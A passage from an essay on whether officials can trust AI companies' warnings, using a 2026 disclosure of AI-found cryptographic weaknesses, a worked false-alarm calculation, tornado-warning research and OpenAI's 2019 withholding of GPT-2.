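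Officials had more information because the companies had told the US government first. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but saw no immediate threat. On 2 December, three days before the companies' statement, the NSA had urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum standards, newer cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect those standards.

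That checking is much better than any documented for June. It is less clear how independent it was, because the British agency may have reproduced the result itself or only reviewed what the Americans showed it. Either way, a government body with deep expertise in codes and no product to sell endorsed the claim.

The companies also didn't act as if they were exaggerating. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and they moved up their own switch to the new standards to the first half of 2027, which costs money. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that online finance relies on. Bitcoin's price still fell sharply. Investors could see that something was wrong but not how much, so withholding the details probably protected the public but also caused some needless alarm.

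A claim to have broken a code can be unusually easy to check. An official can encrypt a random message, send it to the company, and see whether the company can read it. This lets the company prove its claim without revealing its method. If a weakness only makes an attack somewhat easier, the test won't work and a mathematician has to read the argument, which still takes far less time than checking a forecast.

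The events of December partly support both sides of the hype debate. An attacker needs only one capable model, so slow adoption across the economy would offer little protection if a cryptographic method were broken. But the remedy was the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor favour. The US government had finished its first post-quantum cryptography standards in 2024, so networks already had something to move to when the warning came.

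The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The companies announced no pause in their statement. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

### Would officials believe the next warning?

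Repeated exaggeration could lead a sensible official to ignore true warnings. Suppose acting on a warning costs $1 million and prevents a $5 million loss if the warning is true. Acting is worthwhile when the warning has more than a 20% chance of being true. If three of ten warnings are true, each has a 30% chance of being true, and the official should act on all of them. If companies add ten exaggerated warnings that look the same, the chance falls to 15%. The official should then ignore all twenty, and ignoring the three true ones leads to $15 million in losses.

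Checking warnings undoes much of the harm done by false ones. If a quick test passes every true warning and rejects nine in ten false ones, all three true warnings and about 1.7 of the 17 false ones get through. A warning that passes then has a 64% chance of being true.

The clearest evidence that false alarms lead to deaths comes from weather forecasting. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm rates. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the rate was one standard deviation higher. The comparison with AI regulation is limited, because households sheltering from a storm are in a different position from officials weighing a company's claim, and forecasters have no commercial reason to exaggerate.

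There is no comparable data for AI. The best-known false alarm is probably GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI withheld in February 2019 for fear of misuse. OpenAI released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and critics have cited it as a case of a company overstating its model's danger. There is no sign that any official dismissed a later warning because of it. In both 2026 episodes, officials acted within weeks or days, even after years of AI hype.

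Those episodes are a biased sample, because a warning that officials ignored would seldom make the news. They also can't show how officials would treat a warning that is hard to test quickly, such as a developer's forecast that AI will soon double the pace of its own research. Officials would have to rely more on the developer's record in such cases, so past exaggeration would do the most damage there.
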